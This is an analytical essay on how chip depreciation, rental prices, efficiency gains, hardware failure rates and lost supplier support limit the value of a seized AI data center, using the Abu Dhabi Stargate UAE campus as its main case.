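# How Obsolescence and Lost Support Limit the Value of a Seized AI Data Center

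## The argument and what a seizure would capture

An AI data center houses thousands of accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialized for AI computation, along with the power supply, cooling and network that keep them running. Companies use these sites for training, which produces an AI model, and for inference, which runs an existing one. The company that owns a site has the legal right to decide what its machines do. Custody is physical possession and control of the site, regardless of who has legal title. Normally the owner also has custody, or has a contract with whoever does. In a seizure, a government, a faction or an invader takes operating control against the owner's will, leaving the owner with legal title but not custody.

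Oil fields and factories have the same gap between title and custody, but it matters more for AI because so much value sits in one place. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) stresses that concentration and how quickly losing a single site could become a strategic disadvantage. Computing power is also easier to hold than most of what goes into AI. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) contrasted chips, which are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, with algorithms and know-how, which leak. She meant that governments can control chips through export policy, but the same properties would also help an army that seized them.

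One reassuring argument is that a seized AI data center would lose value quickly, so few would bother to take it. According to this argument, the data center is a wasting asset, meaning its value declines over time whatever its holder does, and it also suffers from support dependence, meaning it needs continuing inputs from suppliers, who would stop providing them after a seizure.

### A campus in Abu Dhabi

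A planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi shows what is at stake. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of its first part, a 1-gigawatt data center. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant, and the full campus is planned to reach 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States and named G42, an Emirati AI company, as leader of a consortium with American partners. At full size the campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

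Iran attacked Gulf states with missiles and drones in 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites four people familiar with the project who said it will now probably become a network of sites across the country. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, continues in Abu Dhabi, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026. The 5-gigawatt figure is therefore an ambition, and anyone who seized the site in the near term would find a small fraction of that capacity.

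The cluster's ownership is less clear than its size. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* summarizes 2025 press reports that Washington would allow the Emirates the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the cluster. That would total 2.5 million chips over five years. Just Security also raised the possibility that G42 might own the whole cluster and rent most of it to the American companies, which would then have only a lease, without title or custody. The Emirati government would have little need to seize G42's own share, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

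### What the seizer would hold

Computing equipment accounts for most of a data center's capital cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published in June 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, cites Bank of America research that puts the share at about 80 percent and a breakdown by the research group Epoch AI that puts it at around 70 percent. The lower figure fits Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware. At these shares, Stargate UAE's $30 billion would include $21 billion to $24 billion of computing equipment.

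These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* calculates the number of servers by dividing a site's power by the power density of one Nvidia rack system, and takes the price of each server from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a separate estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, in which mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of spending, nearer to Epoch's split than to Bank of America's. Bernstein puts switches at about 3 percent and storage at 1 or 1.5 percent, but without switches the servers could not work together as a cluster.

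| What the seizer gets | Share of capital cost | What it still needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | About 70% to 80% | Repairs, spare parts, eventual replacements |
| Building, power and cooling | About 20% to 30% | Electricity or fuel, ordinary trades |
| Software | Outside these estimates | Fixes and new versions |
| Stored model weights | Outside these estimates | Nothing, if it can read them; the developer, for newer models |
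| Staff | None | Their willingness to stay |

The items in the bottom rows have no construction cost and may matter most. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who can read the file containing them can run the model. Brookings lists weights, training data and proprietary software alongside the chips as the valuable contents of an advanced site. A company can spend enormous sums to produce weights that fit on a few storage drives, so the price of a building is almost no guide to the value of the data on its disks.

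Computing equipment makes up most of the physical site's cost and loses its value fastest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a useful life (the number of years over which a company writes off its equipment) of four years for computing equipment and 15 years for the building, power and cooling. If computing equipment is 70 percent of the cost and the rest of the site is 30 percent, the equipment accounts for about nine tenths of each year's write-off. The building, power and cooling keep their value far longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimate that a project in the Emirates takes around 22 months from approval to first operation, not counting any delay from the war, so a seizer with its own source of chips would save most of that wait. A seizer without one would have a powered and cooled building but no new chips to put in it.

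Someone who seized a data center might also remove the chips and sell them for whatever used chips are worth by then. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while a product like Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

### Three premises

The argument that a seizure would gain little rests on three premises: chips age, parts and new chips stop arriving, and model updates stop. Each has respectable published support, though most of that work is about subjects other than seizure.

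Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the first two together in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (May 2025). They wrote that AI chips need replacing after only three to five years, and concluded that Washington's strongest tool for making a partner keep its promises is the threat to cut off future export licenses, the government permissions exporters need to ship controlled goods abroad. They were concerned about a host that breaks the security terms of a deal, for example by letting chips reach China. The same threat applies to a host that takes the whole building, which is a more thorough breach.

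In the June 2026 paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that AI systems need frequent updates to remain competitive, so a version running in a local data center will fall behind without continuing access to its provider. They add that hardware in a foreign-operated site still depends on foreign supply chains. They were examining how much sovereignty a country gains by hosting someone else's machines, and concluded that it gains some, but less than it might hope.

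The premises are weaker together than they look individually. Chips age in the lawful owner's hands too, so aging alone doesn't make a data center worth less to a seizer than to the company that paid for it. The seizer's particular disadvantage is that it may be unable to replace chips that wear out or fall behind. Much of that disadvantage goes away if it can get chips elsewhere or never needed the newest model. "Need replacing" is also ambiguous. A chip may break, or it may still work but cost too much to run compared with newer ones. The second problem matters less to a seizer because it never paid for the chip.

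### Who is doing the seizing

How much the premises reduce the value of a seizure depends on who takes the site, and the published discussion concentrates on foreign host governments. Just Security writes that Gulf states might try to seize control of the chips if they concluded that Washington was not keeping its side of the bargain, or if AI became so important that they felt they had to control it. A host seldom needs soldiers to take control because, as Brookings points out, local law may already let a government compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations. But all three premises apply to a host, because the suppliers, the licensing authority and the model developer are in another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a host can tax an operator, require local partners and bargain with a company that has already invested there. A government that seizes the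 site gives up much of that income and influence in return for the machines.

Pooling the chips would also be difficult. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that nationalizing and combining existing data centers "would not be straightforward," and they recommended dividing chips among companies to make this harder. Because of Iranian missiles, officials are considering spreading the Emirati project over many sites, which might also make pooling harder.

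The wasting-asset argument offers almost no protection against a takeover by the owner's own government, so it is not a general reason for calm. If the U.S. government took over an American company's data center in Texas, the site would not need an export license to buy from Nvidia, and the model's developer would probably be subject to American courts. The chips would still age, but a government that can buy new ones need not worry much about that. The argument is somewhat stronger where the owner's government depends on foreign chips, as the Emirati government would if it took over G42's machines.

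A faction or an invader faces the full set of cutoffs and also has to hold the infrastructure the data center depends on. In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the Emirati government, lists substations, cable routes, subsea links, and "every vendor with remote access to its systems." An invader would have to hold or replace the substations, cables and links, and would probably lose the vendors at once. It may also capture a damaged site. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Brookings describes structural damage, interrupted power, and further harm from water released by the fire-suppression systems. Six months later, Reuters found Amazon's cloud services in the region still disrupted, even though Amazon had its engineers, suppliers and money.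 These were strikes rather than seizures, but they show how slowly a damaged site recovers. The continuing danger may explain part of the delay, but an invader would face that danger too, without Amazon's suppliers.

### How fast the prize shrinks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion about seizure in 2024. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he warned that dictatorships hosting American clusters might physically seize them "to build and run AGI themselves" once the race to build it became heated. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work. He thought even an unspoken threat of seizure would be dangerous, and compared putting an AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

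Aschenbrenner's claim depends partly on the size of the cluster. He guessed that AGI would need one costing about $100 billion, or less. Stargate UAE, the campus's one-gigawatt first phase, costs $30 billion, and at that rate all five planned gigawatts would cost about $150 billion. By his guess, the full campus might be enough and the first phase might not, though spreading the machines over several sites would complicate training. His main difference with the Carnegie paper is the time period. The paper covers a data center's value over three to five years, while he has in mind a period in which a few months could be decisive.

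A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. Let v be the value per year that the site yields on the day of the seizure, and let H be its half-life, the time in which that yearly value falls to half. After t years the site yields v × 2^(−t/H) per year. Adding this up over the whole future gives

total value = v × H / ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The share of the total that the seizer has collected by time T is 1 − 2^(−T/H).

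With a half-life of one year, the total is about 1.44 years' worth of value at the initial rate. Half of that total arrives in the first year and 16 percent in the first three months. With a half-life of three years, the total rises to 4.3 years' worth, but only 21 percent of it arrives in the first year. When two separate declines multiply, their rates add. If aging chips alone would halve the value every three years and aging models alone would halve it every year, together they would halve it every nine months, and the total would be 1.08 years' worth. These half-lives are illustrative, not measured.

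Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would earn about $4.8 billion a year. If that revenue halved every year, a seizer would collect about $6.9 billion in total. This is an upper limit because it assumes that customers would keep paying after the seizure. Any delay would lower the total, because the machines lose value even while idle. A six-month outage of the kind that followed the Iranian strikes would reduce it by 29 percent.

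The formula leaves out the harm to the owner, which may be the seizer's aim. A seizer who only wants to deny the machines to others does not care how fast they age. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a holder who could credibly take even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing supply offline could do real harm.

The formula also assumes that value declines smoothly, but it would drop suddenly if the developer could disable the software remotely. And it assumes that no single job matters more than the rest, which Aschenbrenner disputes. If one job could secure a lasting advantage before the asset lost much value, the total value captured would be irrelevant. The formula credits a three-month occupation with 16 percent of the value, but if the decisive job takes three months, the seizer would achieve its whole aim in that time.

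## How quickly the chips fall behind and lose value

No single measured half-life can replace the illustrative ones above, because an AI chip loses value in several ways and at different speeds. A working H100, the accelerator Nvidia released in 2022, does as many calculations per second in its third year as on its first day. But its price changes with supply and demand, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Its share of installed compute, the total computing power of all AI chips in operation, also shrinks as companies install millions more chips.

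A seizer that wants to sell the chips or rent them out cares about their price, and one that is short of electricity cares about the cost of running them. A government racing to build the most capable model, or hoping to frighten others by switching machines off, cares about its share of the world's total computing power. A seizer that only wants to run an existing model for its own ministries may not care much about any of these.

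### Market value

Companies publish the useful lives they assume for their servers. They usually write off the purchase cost in equal yearly amounts, so $1 billion of servers costs $167 million a year over six years and $333 million a year over three. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the figures from the latest annual reports. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells as an accelerator.)

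| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Cut some from six to five in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Moved most to 5.5 in January 2025 |

On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of its equipment's useful life and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's change reduced its 2025 net income by $1.0 billion, while Meta's increased its net income by $2.59 billion. In a filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

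These figures are weak evidence about AI chips. The filings group the chips with other servers and network equipment, and the six-year convention is older than the AI spending boom. Amazon wrote servers off over three years until January 2020, and by 2023 the three largest cloud companies were all using six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). SiliconANGLE expects them to shorten that to about five years. It argues that a chip can spend its first two years training models, the next two on inference for paying users and the last two on less urgent work.

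Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees and says software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, observes that people in this dispute measure value in different ways without saying so. The possible measures include what a company paid for a chip, what the chip earns inside the business, what a buyer would pay for it today, and what the same computing would cost new. The useful lives in company accounts only spread out the purchase price, so they are of very little help in valuing a captured data center for a seizer that paid nothing.

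Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates that AI hardware actually lasts about three years. Tully (2026) reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* that, by Brightman's calculation, an H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth. The second-year figure looks high, because a chip rented out for every hour of the year would have to clear $4.11 an hour after costs to earn that much, and one-year contracts for an H100 cost between $1.90 and $3.10 an hour in 2024. Brightman probably used prices closer to what cloud companies charge for hourly rental, which started higher and fell much further.

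Brightman treats a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its operating expenses and the cost of the capital tied up in it. A seizer has to cover only the operating expenses, so even if chips become obsolete for an owner after three years, a captured chip stays worth running for longer. Brightman also says the equipment can physically run well past three years.

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also doubted that the chips stay useful for long. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, he disputed Nvidia's argument that chips retired from training get used elsewhere. He wrote that Nvidia sells over $115 billion of data center equipment a year and that the market for older chips is a fraction of that size. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and people who can run it, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that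 want to sell. He used rents to test demand and found that they had fallen from over $8 an hour at the peak to $2.10 in December 2025.

Then rents recovered. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* ends with a range of $2.10 to $2.70 for April 2026.

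That price history is a good reason to distrust any half-life calculated from rents. One-year contracts cost about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023, taking the middle of the range. By its low in October 2025, about two and a half years later, the price had fallen 44 percent, which gives a half-life of three years. Six months after that, although the chip itself had not changed, the price was only 21 percent below its 2023 level, which gives a half-life of nearly nine years.

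Other measures kept rising through the summer of 2026. On September 7, Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, put the H100's rental price at $3.28 an hour, up 22 percent in a month (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). By mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The most recent figure, $2.95 for the week to November 28, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index it used. None of these figures is directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's one-year contracts, but all are above the 2025 low.

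A four-year-old chip can get more expensive when chips are scarce. Normally nobody will pay more for an H100 than the same work would cost on Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, but that limit only holds if customers can get Blackwell chips. In the spring of 2026 they mostly couldn't, because buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, SemiAnalysis reported. Memory had also become several times more expensive, so server makers raised their prices and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. Customers turned to the older chips. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

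The demand for older GPUs came largely from AI agents, especially those that write code, and it might not last. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026) argues that rents for older GPUs would be a lot lower without coding agents, and that it is hard to know from outside whether new uses of that size will keep appearing. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* also argues that most of the economic loss comes from technical obsolescence, which is extraordinarily difficult to predict.

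The shortage also raised rents for newer chips faster than for the H100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relays figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn in October 2026. Since January, rents had risen 35 percent for the H100 and 120 percent for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The H100's rent therefore fell almost 40 percent relative to the B200's, even though it rose in dollars. Rents for the H200 rose even more, by 160 percent, although it belongs to the same generation as the H100. Customers seem to have been paying for its much larger memory rather than for a newer design.

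Prices for used chips have been steadier than rents. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reported that its index of resale prices reached a record in March 2026, 18 percent above its level in July 2024. A used H100 sold for $25,000 to $30,000, down from more than $40,000 at the peak in late 2023. Barkr found that chips lose 30 to 40 percent of their list price in the first year and then hold roughly steady for two to four years. These findings don't fit well with Kshirsagar's description of a thin market. Barkr has a stake in the answer because it sells valuations to lenders who accept chips as collateral. Burry has a stake too, and SemiAnalysis arranges some of the rentals it tracks.

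According to Barkr, an H100 installed in a working data center with a secure power supply is worth more than the same chip in a warehouse, because such sites are scarce. Barkr also reports that complete eight-chip servers sell about four times faster than single cards. A seizer who removes the chips and sells them individually would lose both advantages, and buyers would want a further discount for the legal risk.

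Market rent may understate what the chips are worth to a seizer who keeps and uses them, because it is the price for someone who can go elsewhere. A government or faction that nobody will rent to or sell new chips to might reasonably value an H100-hour above the market price. A shortage makes that more likely, so the claim that a seized site is worth little is weakest when chips are hardest to get.

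### Running cost

Each Nvidia generation does more work per unit of electricity, but the gain depends on the task. Barkr cites Nvidia's results in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Nvidia rates the H100 and H200 at up to 700 watts each, the B200 at up to 1,000, and the Blackwell chips in its GB200 racks, which link 72 of them, at up to 1,200. The last column is output divided by power.

| Comparison | Task | Output per chip | Output per watt |
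|---|---|---|---|
| B200 against H100 | Training a large model from scratch | About 2 times | About 1.4 times |
| B200 against H100 | Further training of a finished model | 2.2 times | About 1.5 times |
| GB200 rack against H200 | Inference | Up to 3.4 times | Up to about 2 times |

Other figures are far higher. Kshirsagar cites an index by the data company Silicon Data that puts Blackwell at roughly 25 times more efficient. Nvidia advertised the same multiple when it launched Blackwell in 2024, as a best case for serving very large models from a whole rack. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* reports that Blackwell chips produce 30 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models generate) per second on frontier workloads as H100-generation chips did a year earlier. Part of that gain comes from software, because the new chips were running today's software and the old chips last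 year's. Nvidia promises that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will run inference at as little as a tenth of Blackwell's cost per token, which is also the seller's best case.

Whether an old chip is still worth its electricity comes down to a comparison. Take as the unit of work what one H100 does in an hour. Let p be the price of a kilowatt-hour, E the number of kilowatt-hours the H100 uses for that work, and R the cost of renting a newer chip to do it, power included. Someone who can rent freely should switch the old chip off when

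p × E > R.

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and cooling might bring that to 1.5. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 therefore uses about 15 cents of electricity an hour. In September 2026 a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, and in training it does the work of about two H100s, so R was roughly $3.40. Electricity would have to cost more than $2 per kilowatt-hour to justify turning the H100 off. For the inference work on which SemiAnalysis found a thirtyfold gain, R would be about 23 cents and the threshold only 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which some sites pay. The same H100 can therefore be close to obsolete for serving a huge model but competitive for training a smaller one. SemiAnalysis found customers choosing chips this way, with H100s sometimes the cheapest option for training while the largest models ran best on new racks.

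Electricity was only about 15 cents of the $2.10 rent Kshirsagar quoted, although he wrote that renters of old chips were "just paying to keep the lights on." Most of the remaining cost would have to be buildings, network equipment, staff and financing. Whoever seizes the site gets the buildings and network equipment and owes no interest on them.

His argument is stronger for sites with a fixed power supply. If a data center can't get more electricity, running an old chip means giving up what a newer one would have earned on the same power, which can be many times the electricity bill. That is a strong reason for a cloud company to scrap working H100s, but a seizer with no source of new chips would have nothing to replace them with.

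Cheap power weakens the case further. A host government with its own gas could power the machines for well under 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and p × E would shrink in proportion. An invader running the site on diesel generators would pay much more, but even at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100-hour would take 60 cents of electricity, a fraction of the market rent. The main difficulty would be getting enough fuel, since 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts around the clock.

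### Share of the world's computing power

The seized machines lose ground fastest when the comparison is with everyone else's. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the computing power of the major designers' AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubled roughly every seven months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for Nvidia's chips alone, gave a doubling time of about ten months. If the seizer can't add chips and the rest of the world keeps building, its share after a time t is

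share(t) = share(0) × 2^(−t/T),

where T is the doubling time. The table starts from a hypothetical site with 5 percent of the world's total. The bottom row assumes that growth slows sharply.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| 10 months | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 18 months (assumed) | 4.0% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.25% |

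A chip's share of the world's computing power halves every seven to ten months, several times faster than rents imply its value falls. Much of the disagreement about how fast a seized data center loses value comes from confusing these two rates. H100s earn as much in rent as they did in 2023, but they now make up a tiny part of the world's computing power.

The decline matters most to a holder who wants to threaten a shutdown or compete to train a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. A 5 percent share, enough to worry Carnegie's researchers, would drop below 1 percent in about 16 months at Epoch's faster rate, or 23 months at the slower one, so the holder would have to make the threat early. Training would also have to start early, because developers keep increasing the computing power they use for each new frontier model, and a cluster big enough to train one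 today may not be big enough in two years.

Growth at this pace isn't guaranteed. Barkr reports that about half the data centers planned for 2026 have been delayed by limited grid capacity or shortages of equipment other than chips, which the war in Iran made worse. If those delays last, the world's total will double more slowly and a seized site will keep its share for longer. The shortage that raised H100 rents would help the seizer here too.

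The world's total may also be the wrong comparison. A faction in a civil war may care only about what the other side has, which may be nothing. A country that can't import advanced chips would compare the site with its own stock, which could be growing much more slowly than the world's, so 100,000 H100s might remain a large part of the national total for years after they had become a negligible share of the world's.

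### What better software adds

The analysis so far leaves out software improvements, which can let old chips do more work over time. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, reported in September 2024 that a new release produced 2.7 times as much text per second from an H100 with a small version of Meta's Llama model, and 1.8 times as much with a larger version on four H100s. Such gains depend on how inefficient the earlier software was, so they can't continue indefinitely. The H100 has been in wide use for years, and programmers have probably found most of the easy improvements. Barkr notes that software for Blackwell is still maturing, which suggests the next large gains will go to the newer chips.

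Progress in how developers design and train models has been larger. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that pace continued and an operator could use every improvement, a fixed set of chips would deliver about 23 times as much effective training after three years. An operator who also runs finished models could benefit from vLLM's improvements as well.

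A cut-off operator could still use many software improvements. Anyone can copy vLLM, even under an export ban on chips. Anyone may also download open-weight models, which include some of their makers' advances in training. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculated that the cheapest qualifying open-weight model completes a task at roughly one fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, and argued that demand for such models keeps older GPUs useful. Ornn makes its money from trading in computing time, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion, but older chips do seem to be busy. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*.

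The operator wouldn't have the methods that leading developers keep secret, and some of the methods they publish wouldn't help it. Blackwell chips can calculate directly with four-bit floating-point numbers, which saves memory and time, while an H100 needs at least eight bits. A method built around the four-bit format speeds up a Blackwell chip but does little for an H100. The operator would also need engineers skilled enough to install and adapt the new software, and a seizure could easily drive them away.

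Software also fails to protect the seizer's share, because everyone else gets it too. Let S be the time in which better methods halve the computing needed for a given result, and let f be the seizer's pace of improvement as a fraction of everyone else's. The site's output then grows by 2^(f × t/S), while its share of the world's effective computing power is

share(t) = share(0) × 2^(−t/T) × 2^(−(1−f) × t/S).

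Suppose the seizer improves at half the general pace, a rate assumed rather than measured, and that T is seven months and S is eight. After three years the site would do nearly five times as much useful work as on the day of the seizure, but its share would have fallen from 5 percent to about 0.03 percent, a fifth of the figure in the table above for the same case.

The choice between those two numbers depends on whether the seizer's goal is fixed or competitive. A training run that would have taken the site twelve months on the day of the seizure would take about seven if it started a year later. If the seizer only needs a model of that quality, such as one for translation or intelligence work, its machines have become more useful with age. They have not become more useful for building a better model than its rivals have, because a developer who started with an identical site and kept up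 with advances in both chips and methods would by then finish the same run in under six weeks.

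## Keeping the machines running without the manufacturer

A seized site is useful only while its machines run, and in a large cluster something breaks every few hours. Chips stop responding, or their memory returns corrupted data. Network cables fail, as do the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light for fiber links. Drives, power supplies and cooling equipment break too, but these failures usually stop fewer jobs than chip failures do.

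The lawful owner can get help from its suppliers. Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years. It also sells a support service, described in NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support*, that adds troubleshooting, along with maintenance and updates for licensed software. The company issues new drivers (the programs an operating system uses to control the chip) and firmware (code stored on the hardware) to fix bugs and close security holes. Some customers work directly with Nvidia's engineers.

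Whoever seized the data center would probably lose most of the manufacturer's support at once. How much that matters depends on how many chips fail permanently and whether anyone else can do the manufacturer's job.

### How often things break

The best-known record is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Meta planned 47 of those stops, for work such as firmware upgrades. Of the 419 unexpected stops, faulty GPUs caused 148 and faults in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside each GPU's processor caused 72, together about half.

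Meta's figures don't quite agree with each other. The rows of its table add up to 419 only if faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, but the share printed next to that number, 30.1 percent, corresponds to 126. Scaled up to a year, the chip and memory faults come to

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1 percent

of the GPUs, or 8.2 percent with the lower count.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a higher failure rate of one per H100 every 50,000 hours, or 17.5 percent a year. Attributing all 419 of Meta's unexpected interruptions to GPUs, including those caused by software bugs and network faults, produces almost exactly the same rate. This figure is a reasonable guide to how often a training job stops, but it would greatly exaggerate how fast a seized site loses chips.

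Meta has since become better at this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory had become the largest cause, at 22.9 percent of interruptions, while faulty GPU computation had dropped from first to fourth, at 7.4 percent. If each server holds eight GPUs, chip and memory faults now affect about 3 percent of GPUs a year. Devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, including some GPUs, caused another 18 percent of interruptions, and counting all of these would raise the rate to about 5 percent. Meta credits part of the improvement to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs, but a seizer that did the same would be setting aside chips it can't replace.

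Memory was much less of a problem on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analyzed 855 days of its error logs, up to May 2024, and found GPU memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. The difference from Meta's result may come from the chips, since Delta's results rest mainly on older A100s and A40s. One production study found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on A100s, according to *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training jobs. Delta's weakest component was a small processor on each GPU that takes over some of the driver's tasks. An error in that processor requires rebooting the whole server, and one such error took a server out of service for 23 hours. Even so, the average GPU server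 was available 99.5 percent of the time.

For Blackwell, the most detailed evidence comes from 504 B200s in 63 servers, which a group of mostly Korean companies used to train a language model in 2025. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days. Ten produced a GPU error code, and five of those involved NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Ten faults in 55 days would be an annual rate of 13 percent of the GPUs, worse than Meta's figure for 2024, although ten events are too few to give a reliable rate. None of the ten codes meant that a chip was dead, and for each one Nvidia prescribes restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

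### From failed jobs to dead chips

Raw failure counts can greatly overstate permanent losses. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper about network faults, reports that a ByteDance cluster of 9,600 GPUs recorded 38,236 explicit failures in three months, or about four per GPU. If each failure had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have run out of chips in about three weeks, yet it spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

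*Leto* cites two estimates of how many failures are resolved by a restart on the same hardware: 22.7 percent across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to Meta's 9.1 percent, between 2.5 and 7 percent of GPUs a year would have a more serious fault. This conversion is rough because the shares cover failures of every kind. Many of the remaining faults also need only a reset or a reboot, so the 9.1 percent is an upper bound on the share of GPUs that Meta's cluster was losing permanently.

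The closest thing to a test of running AI hardware without the manufacturer is a cluster built from second-hand parts. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one from 128 used V100s, which Nvidia released in 2018, and used processors, motherboards and network cards. They stress-tested the GPUs, rejected the weak ones and installed 10 percent more than they needed. The cluster then served language models for a year, although its GPUs had probably spent about three years in commercial data centers before that.

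A seizer would probably do somewhat worse. The sample was small, at 128 hand-picked chips over one year, and the group could replace a V100 for about $60, whereas a B200 costs $75,000 by its calculation.

Figures on permanent chip failures are scarce. The blogger Goedecke relays a reader's comment that an academic cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, which would be under 4 percent a year, though nobody seems to have checked it. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures during inference, cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month. If that rate is for servers with eight GPUs each, it equals at most 3 to 7.5 percent per GPU a year, since some of the failures may have been in other parts. But IBM also reported that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor, which a seizer would no longer have.

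### What a site loses without spares

Let N(0) be the number of working GPUs on the day of the seizure and λ the share that die each year. With no repairs and no replacements, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−λt).

At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 76,000 left after three years (e^(−0.27) ≈ 0.76). At 3 percent, it would have about 91,000. Even at the pessimistic rate, the fleet would take 7.7 years to halve. The chips' market value and their share of the world's computing power are both likely to halve much sooner.

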